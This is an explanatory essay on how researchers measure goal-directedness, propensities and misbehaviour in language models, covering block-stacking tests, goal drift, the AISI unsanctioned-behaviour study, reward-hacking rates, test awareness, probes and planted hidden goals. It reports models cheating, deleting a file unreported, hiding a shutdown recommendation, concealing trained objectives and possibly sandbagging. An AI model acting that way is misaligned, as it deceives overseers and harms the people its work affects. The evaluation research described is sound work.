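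*R* is the total reward and E is its average. π is the model's actual policy, π₀ chooses at random, and π\* is the best policy available to an agent with the model's abilities. A model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

The tasks involve three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10 per cent. One reading of a 9-centimetre block is typically off by almost a centimetre, and the average of nine readings by about 0.3 centimetres.

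| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower of two | Estimating the height of one block |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random disturbances and distractions | The same three, and building a specified arrangement |
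| Combined | Do the same without being given the heights | All five |

For the first task, Everitt and colleagues ask the model to estimate the height of a single block. They record its errors over many trials, then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size, picks the two blocks that seem tallest to it and stacks them. The average height of the simulated towers shows what the model could have achieved.

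With four blocks, a tower of two random blocks is 15 centimetres high on average, and a tower of the two tallest is 17. Suppose the simulated agent averages 16.8 centimetres and the real model 16.4. The model's score is (16.4 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.78. A model that measured the blocks badly might build lower towers and still score 1, if it did as well as its measuring ability allowed.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, falling short by less than the margin of error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then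 built a worse tower than it could have without taking any more measurements.

The score also distinguished models that a ranking by performance would have grouped together. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so they scored lower. No model completed the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high on it because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

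If models fall short because they aren't trying, encouragement should help. The researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in one prompt, and in another that its answer didn't matter, so why bother. The first prompt improved its towers and the second made them worse, particularly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did not do as well as its measuring ability allowed.

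Another possible explanation is that models get worse as a conversation grows longer. To check this, the researchers gave the Gemini models the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length was not the main reason for the shortfall, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was sometimes an exception.

A model may take few measurements for reasons other than lack of effort. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two tallest-looking blocks four times each and the others once, and built the best possible tower. A model may also have learned in training to finish quickly or keep its answers short. It would then score low because it was balancing that goal against the one it was given.

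The method has a more serious weakness as a safety test, because it assumes that models try harder on the small tasks than on the large ones. A model that deliberately did badly on both would appear to have little ability and to use all of it, so it could score 1 while hiding most of what it can do.

### Tendencies that can be too weak or too strong

Another way to separate propensity from capability is to ask questions so easy that ability hardly matters. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, did this for four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. They wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each tendency.

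One example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model will take the $10 and a reckless one will try for the $500, so a model does best if its aversion to risk lies within a certain band. More ability, by contrast, never makes a correct answer less likely. The researchers express this as:

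> P(success) = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the band for a particular question. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The number *a* sets how sharply success falls at the limits, and *A* scales the result so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. If there is no upper limit, the last term becomes 1, and the formula reduces to a standard one for ability from educational testing.

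To test whether the estimates of θ reflected the models' tendencies, the researchers gave 12 models system prompts that pushed them towards one end of a tendency or the other, on a scale from −3 to +3. In most cases the estimate closely followed the prompt, with a correlation of at least 0.9, but Nemotron barely responded to prompts about introversion, with a correlation of 0.12. Without any system prompt, Llama 3.2 had a strong preference for risk, with an estimate of −2.79.

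Romero-Alvarado's group also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. On benchmarks the predictor had not seen, where such information is most useful, adding propensities to capabilities raised the score slightly, by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. On benchmarks it had seen, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

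These measurements concern tendencies, which need not be goals. A model that prefers red objects, for example, isn't necessarily trying to bring anything about. Because a sentence in the prompt can greatly change most of these tendencies, the estimates usually describe the model with its prompt better than the network alone.

### Keeping a goal during a long task

An agent may at first apply its full abilities to a goal and later stop pursuing it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this in a simulated investment firm. In the system prompt, they instructed an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then used news stories and emails to press it towards the other goal, without instructing it to change.

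They measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80 per cent of its available budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent with it, its drift score was 0.2. This partly controls for ability, because an agent that was bad at identifying suitable companies would presumably be bad at it in both runs.

All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal". Arike and colleagues also noticed that emails worked better when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest. Some agents may therefore have kept a more general goal of being helpful and changed only their view of what it required.

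In a harder version, agents had instructions to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch in 240 runs, even when the profit phase had filled more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters. Agents were more likely to keep old shares they should have sold than to buy unsuitable new ones.

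To find out why, the researchers replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced only the agent's side of the first phase with random text, drift grew with the number of nonsensical replies. They concluded that agents tend to repeat their own earlier patterns of behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this conclusion were not statistically significant. An agent that does this may just have a habit that its instructions are too weak to override, rather than a new goal.

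In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that newer models hardly drifted in 30 steps under the same kind of pressure. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, many continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted it. Some of the others seemed to recognise the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the shares they already held.

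One such failure, by GPT-5 mini, probably came from misunderstanding the instruction. The model followed the goal imperfectly under one prompt, but consistently once the prompt made clear that the whole budget included shares it already held. All these experiments also test goals supplied by a prompt, whereas the most worrying goals are ones that a model might acquire in training.

### Changing the situation one factor at a time

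*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) studies "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions that a model takes on its own and that violate norms or people's intentions. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave models opportunities to behave this way. In one scenario, a model that sorts messages for a chief executive could hide a recommendation to discontinue the model. The researchers avoided the word "misaligned" because it implies that the model's values cause the behaviour, and other explanations were often possible.

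The study ran 23 models in 11 environments and collected 628,653 samples. With a few exceptions, it varied 12 factors independently in every environment. It classed six of them as strategic because theories of goal-seeking agents suggest that these should affect whether misbehaving is worthwhile.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| The prompt gives the model a goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned actions |
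| The model's goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| The model faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| People will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| The action would achieve its purpose | Date of the scenario |
| Its written reasoning is private | Label for its written reasoning |

The researchers care more about what changes a model's behaviour than about how often the behaviour occurs. If a model resists being switched off in an elaborate scenario, it may have a tendency towards self-preservation, or the scenario may be so well crafted that it could have pushed the model into almost anything. If researchers remove the threat and change nothing else, the first explanation predicts that the model will interfere less, while the second gives no particular reason to expect this.

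#### Odds and logistic regression

To estimate the effect of each factor, Järviniemi and colleagues use logistic regression:

> P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁(*F*₁) − … − *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂)))

*F*₁ to *F*₁₂ are the factors, and *b* sets the starting rate for a given model and environment. Each *c* shows how much a factor raises or lowers the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time, the odds are 1 to 9. A factor that doubles them makes the odds 2 to 9, which is a probability of about 18 per cent.

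The researchers report odds ratios because the meaning of a difference in percentage points can depend heavily on the starting rate. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent multiplies the odds by about 5.2, while a rise from 50 to 54 per cent multiplies them by only about 1.2. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1 to about 2 per cent, from 33 to about 50, or from 96 to about 98. Evaluators can therefore use odds ratios to compare a factor's effect on a model that rarely misbehaves with its effect on one that often does.

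To measure how much the strategic factors matter overall, the researchers fitted the model with only the strategic factors, with only the non-strategic ones, with all 12 and with none. Suppose that the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all of them together by 100. Adding the strategic factors then improves the fit by 60 if they are added first and by 50 if they are added after the others. The average is 55, or 55 per cent of the total improvement.

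#### What explained the behaviour

By this measure, strategic and non-strategic factors explained behaviour about equally. The strategic share was between 30 and 70 per cent for most of the 17 models with enough data. The relative weight of the two factor types showed no clear trend across four groups of models sorted by capability. The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, and instructions about misaligned actions or independence.

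There was some evidence that more capable models respond more strongly to goal conflict. The effect was especially large in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, but much of it came from one environment, in which an employee asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the employee to clarify the request first, despite the deadline. The researchers counted this as unsanctioned, but it could be ordinary caution about a tense situation.

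The factor closest to a direct test of goals was whether an action would achieve its purpose. A model that hides a message to keep its boss from learning something should have less reason to hide it if the boss will find out anyway. This resembles Kenton's test of whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The factor had little influence, which is some evidence that the models were not acting for the sake of the consequences. But the relevant details were often subtle, and the models may not have noticed them.

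The regression is also limited by its assumption that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. A cunning agent wouldn't behave that way. It might ignore the chance of being caught when it has nothing to gain, and care about it a great deal when its goals conflict with its employer's. The regression has no term for such a combination, so it could miss part of what makes behaviour strategic. In a check on a few models and environments, even a version with extra factors explained on average only about half of the variation that the best possible function of the conditions could have explained.

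### Circular analysis

When Järviniemi and colleagues first built their environments, they typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour at all, so they changed the environments until some appeared. This practice is common in misalignment research and is a reasonable way to show that a model's safeguards can fail, but it can bias an experiment meant to show why they fail.

Suppose a researcher writes a scenario in which a company plans to replace a model, and the model behaves well. The researcher rewords the scenario until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat of replacement and finds that it misbehaves less often. This drop could occur even if the model was not trying to protect itself. The researcher chose the wording because it worked with the threat in place, and some of its success may have depended on accidents of the exact text, which almost any later change could spoil. This is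 called circular analysis, because the process that selected the scenario also helps to produce the result.

To guard against it, they tested each revision on random combinations of the 12 factors and on randomly chosen models, and tried to raise the average rate of unsanctioned behaviour across all of them. A revision that worked only under threat would have had less influence on the final design. They also preregistered their research questions and main analyses.

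The protection is incomplete. The researchers included a goal conflict in 75 per cent of samples to see more unsanctioned behaviour, so the revisions had more chance to adapt to scenarios with a conflict than to those without. They think the resulting bias is small. Even with these precautions, the environments are not typical of ordinary use, because the researchers designed them to make misbehaviour more likely.

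### What a cheating rate leaves out

Many safety tests report only how often something happened. For example, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures reward hacking (cheating to complete a task) as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

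Such differences help someone choose an agent for similar work, but they don't reveal what the agents were aiming at. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent may have known about the other team and not cared, or it may never have checked whether anyone was using the file. A researcher using Järviniemi's method would vary how prominently the file's users appeared, how much space the agent needed and whether anyone would review the deletion. An agent that deleted the file only when nobody would review this would be more worrying than one that overlooked the file's users every time.

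*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the inference that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. This is plausible, but the rate of cheating on minor tasks can't establish it, because a model might take more care when more is at stake, or face more temptation. An evaluator could test the inference by changing only the stakes of a task.

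Cheating rates can change a great deal with the conditions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which AI agents worked with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Some agents had earlier seen a record in which a teammate's cheat was accepted, and others had seen an empty one. When both groups later faced the same new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of the first group cheated, compared with 32 per cent of the second. Either figure alone would have misrepresented how these agents behave in general.

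Even the ranking of models can depend on the test. In the email scenario from the AISI study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the unsanctioned action 53 per cent of the time and GPT-4o never did. In another scenario, where models reviewed evidence that copies of themselves had cheated, the rates were 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 89 per cent for GPT-4o. The researchers add that some failures in the second scenario may come from confusion about the task, so a high rate could partly reflect a lack of ability.

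A measured rate also depends on how well the evaluator detects cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures show what its tool detected and aren't "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". UK AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

### Models that recognise a test

Controlled experiments and simple counts are both less reliable if a model behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition or suspicion of a test "evaluation awareness".

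Tests can greatly understate how often a model cheats if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model cheats in 0.8 per cent of test runs but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, it cheats in 1.6 per cent of the others. If it recognises 95 per cent of them, it cheats in 16 per cent of the others. An evaluator therefore can't interpret a very low rate without some idea of how often the model recognised the test. Tests could also overstate misbehaviour, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may misbehave to suit the story.

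In the AISI study, an automated reader checked the models' written reasoning for signs of suspicion and found the highest rates in the Claude 4.5 models. As the researchers had expected, goal conflicts and threats made these models more likely to express suspicion, but at most doubled the odds. The researchers were surprised that whether an action would be reviewed, or would work, had about as much influence.

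These results complicate the main findings, because a goal conflict might both give a model a reason to misbehave and make it suspect a test. If suspicion makes the model behave better, the two effects partly cancel, and the regression will underestimate how much a real conflict would increase misbehaviour. Comparing runs in which the model suspected a test with the rest doesn't fully solve the problem, because whatever made the model suspicious may also have affected its behaviour in other ways.

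Silence also doesn't prove that a model suspected nothing, because it may not write its suspicion down. The AISI researchers also could not read the full reasoning of many of their models. They directly varied one possible clue by using a reasoning label that often appears in published alignment tests. The label had a small effect on the most capable models, so even a minor detail can slightly change the behaviour a test is meant to measure.

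### Powers or a longer record of behaviour

Järviniemi and colleagues find it useful to view language models as having latent properties, such as a propensity for self-preservation, and say that researchers should try to infer these properties instead of only counting what models do. A powers theorist could agree with all of this. But Järviniemi and colleagues call their method "behaviourist in nature", because they did not model what the systems believed about their situation or what outcomes the systems were acting towards.

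A behavioural theorist can treat the effect of goal conflict as a short description of thousands of runs, like one of Dennett's patterns, while a powers theorist can treat it as an estimate of how strongly something in the model responds to conflict. Both will make the same predictions from it, so neither can use the regression to refute the other.

The experiments still give a powers theorist more than a count would. By changing one factor at a time, researchers gain evidence about what a model would have done in other circumstances, and on the powers account such counterfactuals are symptoms of a disposition. Everitt's method comes even closer to attributing a power, because it credits a model with an ability the model is not using, much as we call dry salt soluble. The models' ranking by goal-directedness also stayed roughly the same across the block tasks, which Everitt and colleagues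 take as a sign of an intrinsic property. A behavioural theorist can reply that the evidence is behaviour on the subtasks and the whole tasks, and that a stable ranking is just another pattern in that behaviour.

GPT-5 took no unsanctioned action in 10 of the 11 AISI environments. In the most heavily sampled of these 10, it had 793 opportunities to take one, so its true rate under that mix of conditions is probably no higher than about 0.4 per cent. But a regression needs some cases of misbehaviour to show what makes it more or less common. For six of the 23 models, the data were so limited that the estimates largely reflected the researchers' starting assumptions.

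Anyone who suspects that GPT-5 has a masked tendency to misbehave has to say what masks it. If the mask is the presence of a human reviewer, the tendency should appear when no reviewer is mentioned, and the study already varied this in most environments. If the mask is something else, researchers can add it as a thirteenth factor. But if no condition they could create would reveal the tendency, more samples would only show more good behaviour, and any evidence for the tendency would have to come from the model's internal states or its training.

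## Checking a goal against the model's internal states

Someone with a model's weights can record its activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. When a model behaves well in every test anyone can devise, its activations are the obvious place to look for a goal. But if a goal is just a pattern in behaviour, it isn't clear why anything inside the model should matter.

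### Whether internals matter once behaviour is fixed

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, used to argue that goal-directedness depends only on behaviour. People ask whether an AI system is goal-directed because they want to know whether it will be safe and useful, and both depend on what it does. He concluded that two systems that behave alike in every possible situation must be equally goal-directed, even if one of them plans and the other is a lookup table that pairs every possible input with a reply.

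The conclusion doesn't follow, because even if safety depends only on behaviour, goal-directedness could be one of the internal causes of that behaviour. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, used anger as an example. We want to know whether people are angry partly because it helps us predict whether they will hit us, but people can be angry without hitting anyone, and they can pretend to be angry. Shimi replied that if real and pretended anger would lead to exactly the same behaviour in every situation, the difference couldn't matter to someone who only wanted to avoid being hit. He granted that his original argument probably failed, but still wanted to call two systems equally goal-directed if they always behaved alike.

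Ngo also objected to reasoning from "every situation". A lookup table that covered only 100-token prompts, with a vocabulary of 100,000, would need 10⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A finite system that copes with unfamiliar inputs has to work out its replies, and Ngo doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that always behaved alike but had substantially different cognition. He thought such a remote case shouldn't shape our everyday concepts. His own example was AlphaGo, a Go program that searches through many possible continuations of a game. One of its component networks plays well without any search. An onlooker might not notice the difference between the full program and the network, but knowing about it helps to predict how each will play in new positions.

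This is a good reason to look inside a system, though it doesn't show that Shimi's definition is wrong. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi clarified that he never meant to rule out internal evidence. He still thinks that what we care about is a range of possible behaviours, but says that checking for goal-directedness probably requires knowing a system's structure, since nobody can observe all those behaviours. *Behavior versus structure* makes the similar point that a system's internal structure determines all the ways it could act, including the dangerous things it would do on certain inputs.

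A behavioural theorist can therefore use activations as further evidence for a prediction, much as an engineer might inspect a bridge instead of testing it with heavier loads. A powers theorist hopes to find the causal base of a power, the internal state that makes the model behave as it does. The powers theorist doesn't have to agree with Ngo, because a lookup table that reached the same outcome by many routes and despite disturbances would still have the power that Tugby describes, although its causal base would be very strange.

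Under the stricter definition in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an agent is mechanistically goal-directed, roughly, if we can separate it into a fairly compact goal and an optimisation process that pursues that goal. A thermostat easily meets this definition because its dial is separate from its switch, but the lookup table does not. Whether a language model meets it is an empirical question, and researchers can't answer it just by finding information about a goal somewhere in the network.

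### Reading information and showing that the model uses it

Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an evaluator would need to identify both the proposition a model represents and the model's attitude to it, such as belief or desire. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Even after identifying the proposition, the evaluator would need to know whether the model represents an earthquake, for example, as something that has happened or as something to bring about, a difference that matters a great deal for safety.

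Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a "thought logging" system, which would list a model's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. He expects the work to take decades.

Existing methods give two kinds of evidence about what an internal state represents. The first is evidence that the state carries information about something, such as cats, which it does if it reliably occurs when the input contains cats. The second is evidence that the model uses the state to represent cats, which it does if the state affects what the model does about cats. Researchers usually test for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some fact from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there but not that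 the model uses it, because activations carry a lot of information about the prompt, including details that make no difference to the reply.

To show that a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to read from its activations which squares held black and white tiles. When researchers altered an activation pattern so that it represented a white tile instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence than the probes' accuracy alone that the network relies on an internal representation of the board.

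The Othello result concerns something like a belief. Chalmers points out that probing does not obviously extend to goals, because researchers need labelled examples to train a probe. In Othello they know where the tiles are, but they have no independent record of what a language model wants. The name researchers give to an internal pattern can also mislead. They have found a pattern in one of the Claude models that is active when the model is sycophantic, but Chalmers observes that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone the explicit goal of flattering anyone. An evaluator who found this pattern in the chatbot that seems to prolong conversations would confirm only that it flatters its users, which the transcripts already showed.

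Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. For example, people have a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France even while they are asleep. If a model has a latent goal in Tugby's sense, its activations may show no trace of the goal until the model receives the right prompt. An evaluator who probes activations therefore still has to choose the situations in which to probe.

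### An agent's map of its grid

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, the model that moved through text maps towards a goal square. They showed it the whole grid because even a leading model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, backtracked needlessly and moved towards known dead ends when part of the grid was hidden. Such failures would have made it hard to tell whether the model lacked ability or purpose.

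They first checked whether the agent was following the goal or some habit tied to the layout. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no statistically significant difference in the agent's performance. The agent in CoinRun, which had learned to go right, would presumably have failed badly on a reflected level.

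To find out what the agent represented, the researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its written reasoning. They trained a probe to take these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predict whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produced a map. A probe with a hidden layer labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and 75.7 per cent on 11 by 11 grids. A simpler linear probe labelled 39.1 per cent correctly on those grids.

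The maps were blurred. The probe rarely missed the goal, but it often labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal too, and it located walls poorly. The single most likely square for the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

#### Mistakes that fit the map

These maps allow a test that behaviour alone doesn't. Suppose the goal is directly to the agent's right, but the agent's internal map puts it directly above. Moving up is a mistake on the real grid, but it is the right move for an agent that is using this map to reach the goal. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 57.9 per cent of the agent's mistaken moves were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from inaccurate representations and not from a lack of goal-directedness. A comparison with the model's abilities, like Everitt's, could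 not have traced a particular wrong move to a particular wrong belief.

However, the figure needs a baseline, because some mistakes will fit a wrong map by luck. There are only four possible moves, and on an open grid two of them are often equally good. The researchers also report that, of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6 per cent were right on the real grid for the smallest grids and 61.1 per cent for the largest. Overall, the agent's moves were optimal about 87 per cent of the time on the real grid and 82.5 per cent of the time on the decoded one. If the decoded map were exactly what the agent believed, it should predict the moves better than the real grid does.

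Arghal and colleagues suggest that they lost information by reducing a blurred map to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps fitted more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. But with more candidates, any move is more likely to fit one of them. Another possibility is that the agent doesn't depend on this map alone, since a language model can go back to the text of the grid while it reasons.

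The maps also became harder to read as the agent reasoned. The probe's accuracy fell from about 75 per cent before the written reasoning to 60 per cent after it, while information about the next move became clearer. A separate decoder that predicted a whole series of moves at once got the next one right 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, it did better with the activations from before the reasoning. It predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, low but far above the 0.1 per cent expected by chance. Larger decoders weren't consistently better, which is some evidence that the decoder was reading plans from the model rather than solving the maze itself.

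#### Changing the activations

The researchers then tried to show that the agent uses this information. They took pairs of grids that differed only in where the agent or the goal was, chosen so that the best moves were different. Using a method called activation patching, they ran the model on one grid, replaced some of its activations with those from the other, and checked whether its move changed.

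Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs. Patching all layers together changed it only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the last token before the answer. In 144 control runs, where both grids called for the same move, patching left the move unchanged, so the changes in the other runs were not just the result of damaging the model.

The successful patches do not show that the map decoded by the probe guides the agent's moves. Replacing the activations for the grid at every layer is almost the same as giving the model a different grid to read, and replacing them just before the answer comes close to copying the answer across. Arghal and colleagues think the relevant information is spread over many layers and say that establishing a causal link remains an open challenge. An evaluator can therefore say that GPT-OSS-20B has a rough map of its surroundings, but not yet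 that it uses the map to choose its moves. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about the Othello network.

### Does the agent want keys?

In some of the grids, Arghal and colleagues added a key. The agent picked it up automatically if it stepped on that square.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs in which the agent took the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door | 100% | 100% |
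| Key, but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short routes, one with a useless key | 71.4% | 67.3% |

When there was a key and no door, the agent rarely made a wrong move, but 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

A system-property theorist would ask whether the agent reaches the key by different routes and despite obstacles. It does so perfectly when a door blocks the way, but then the key is a means to the goal square. In the grid without a door, the agent usually leaves the key alone. It takes a useless key in most runs only where the key lies on one of two equally short routes, so it is at most slightly directed towards keys.

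If we treat each run as a single choice between taking the key and leaving it, MEG gives odd results. In the grid without a door, the score is 0.24 nats with a negative β, as if the agent were avoiding keys. In the grid with two routes, the score is 0.06 nats with a positive β, so the agent seems to like keys slightly. The results differ in this way because a goal of only collecting keys ignores the extra length of a detour. A utility function that strongly favours a short path and gives a small bonus for a key would fit both results better.

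Someone who takes the intentional stance could instead attribute a mistaken belief to the agent. Even when there was no door, the prompt for these grids explained that keys open doors and stressed that the agent must get the key first. An agent that wanted only to reach the goal square might therefore sometimes treat the key as necessary. To test this, the researchers could add a sentence to the prompt saying that keys do nothing in this grid. If the agent stopped collecting them, a mistaken belief would explain its behaviour better than a liking for keys.

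A powers theorist can say that the agent has a weak tendency to approach keys, which it keeps even in the 83 per cent of runs where it leaves the key behind. On this view, the instruction to take the shortest path masks the tendency. The grid with two routes supports this to some extent, because taking the key there requires no detour and the agent takes it much more often. But this grid was also much harder in other ways. A better experiment would use one layout and move the key a square at a time, so that the detour grew from nothing to several steps.

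The powers theorist would also want to find the tendency's causal base, which nobody has looked for. The probes had labels for the agent, the goal, walls and open floor, but not for keys. A researcher could run the existing probe on these grids to see whether it labels the key's square as a goal, especially in runs where the agent turns towards it. If it did, that would suggest that the model represents the key as it represents its destination. The researcher could then try to erase the key from the activations and see whether the detours stopped. However, patching a single layer failed to redirect the agent even when the researchers moved the real goal, so a similar failure with the key would not be evidence that the agent doesn't want it.

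On present evidence, the agent has a bias towards keys, and calling this a goal predicts nothing that the word "bias" doesn't.

### Classifiers for goal-directedness

Arghal and colleagues knew what they had asked the agent to do, so they could label the goal square for their probe. In an earlier paper, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness in general, without specifying a goal.

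They began with small artificial environments and two ways of producing a policy. One is to choose a policy at random. The other is to choose a reward function at random and then find a policy that does well by it. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the ratio of its probability under these two procedures:

> *G*(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large system, but a classifier can estimate it. Researchers produce equal numbers of policies in both ways and train the classifier to predict where each one came from. If it gives a probability *p* that a policy came from a reward function, Bayes' theorem implies that *G* = *p* / (1 − *p*). A policy with *p* = 0.8 scores 4. In these environments, the most useful clue was whether the policy took actions that left it where it was, since policies that pursue a reward tend not to.

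Xu and Rivera also compared "sparse" rewards, which depend on only a few situations, with rewards spread over all of them. They reasoned that policies for sparse rewards have to look further ahead. To apply this to language models, they trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token of each answer and others from a single random token, which the researchers treated as a counterpart of sparse reward. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds of model from their activations. It also worked on models trained on a different set of mathematics problems, and it placed models that learned from ten tokens between the other two.

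The result shows that a training method can have a detectable effect on a model's activations, but the connection with goals is weak. Learning from one random token of an answer doesn't obviously require more foresight than learning from every token. A model trained on one token per answer also gets much less information from each example, so the classifier may have detected how much the model had learned.

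Rajcic and Søgaard have a more general objection to such classifiers. Two systems can have the same goal but implement it in completely different ways, so a classifier that has learned to recognise the goal of getting cheese in some systems may not recognise it in another. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the system. A mouse that searches for cheese may represent only something yellow, in which case its internal states don't determine that its goal is cheese.

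To support the objection, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than guessing, and they conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in a network. That conclusion is too strong. They admit that the failure could be due to the kind of classifier they used, and sorting points into two groups barely counts as a goal. The weights also determine everything a network does, so unless the same rule solved both tasks, one could tell which task a network had learned by testing it on examples from both. The experiment shows that raw weights can be very hard to interpret, so a probe's failure to find a goal in them is poor evidence that no goal is encoded there.

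They have better grounds for doubting that a goal must appear as a representation of the desired outcome. They cite research in which brain cells in mice tracked the animal's progress through a task. Evaluators could look for similar tracking in language models. Arghal and colleagues used the agent's activations to estimate its distance from the goal square, with an average error of about three steps.

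### Models with planted goals

Researchers can obtain the labels that Chalmers says are missing by planting a goal in a model and seeing whether people who don't know about it can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with an objective of reward hacking, which they also trained the model to conceal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

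Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours and used an AI agent as the investigator. Some models were trained on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, which had supposedly shown it in tests. Models trained on the documents showed the behaviour when a prompt told them they were PRISM-4, so it carried over from descriptions to new conversations. The behaviour may have belonged to the character and not to the network, since the researchers used such a prompt in their tests too.

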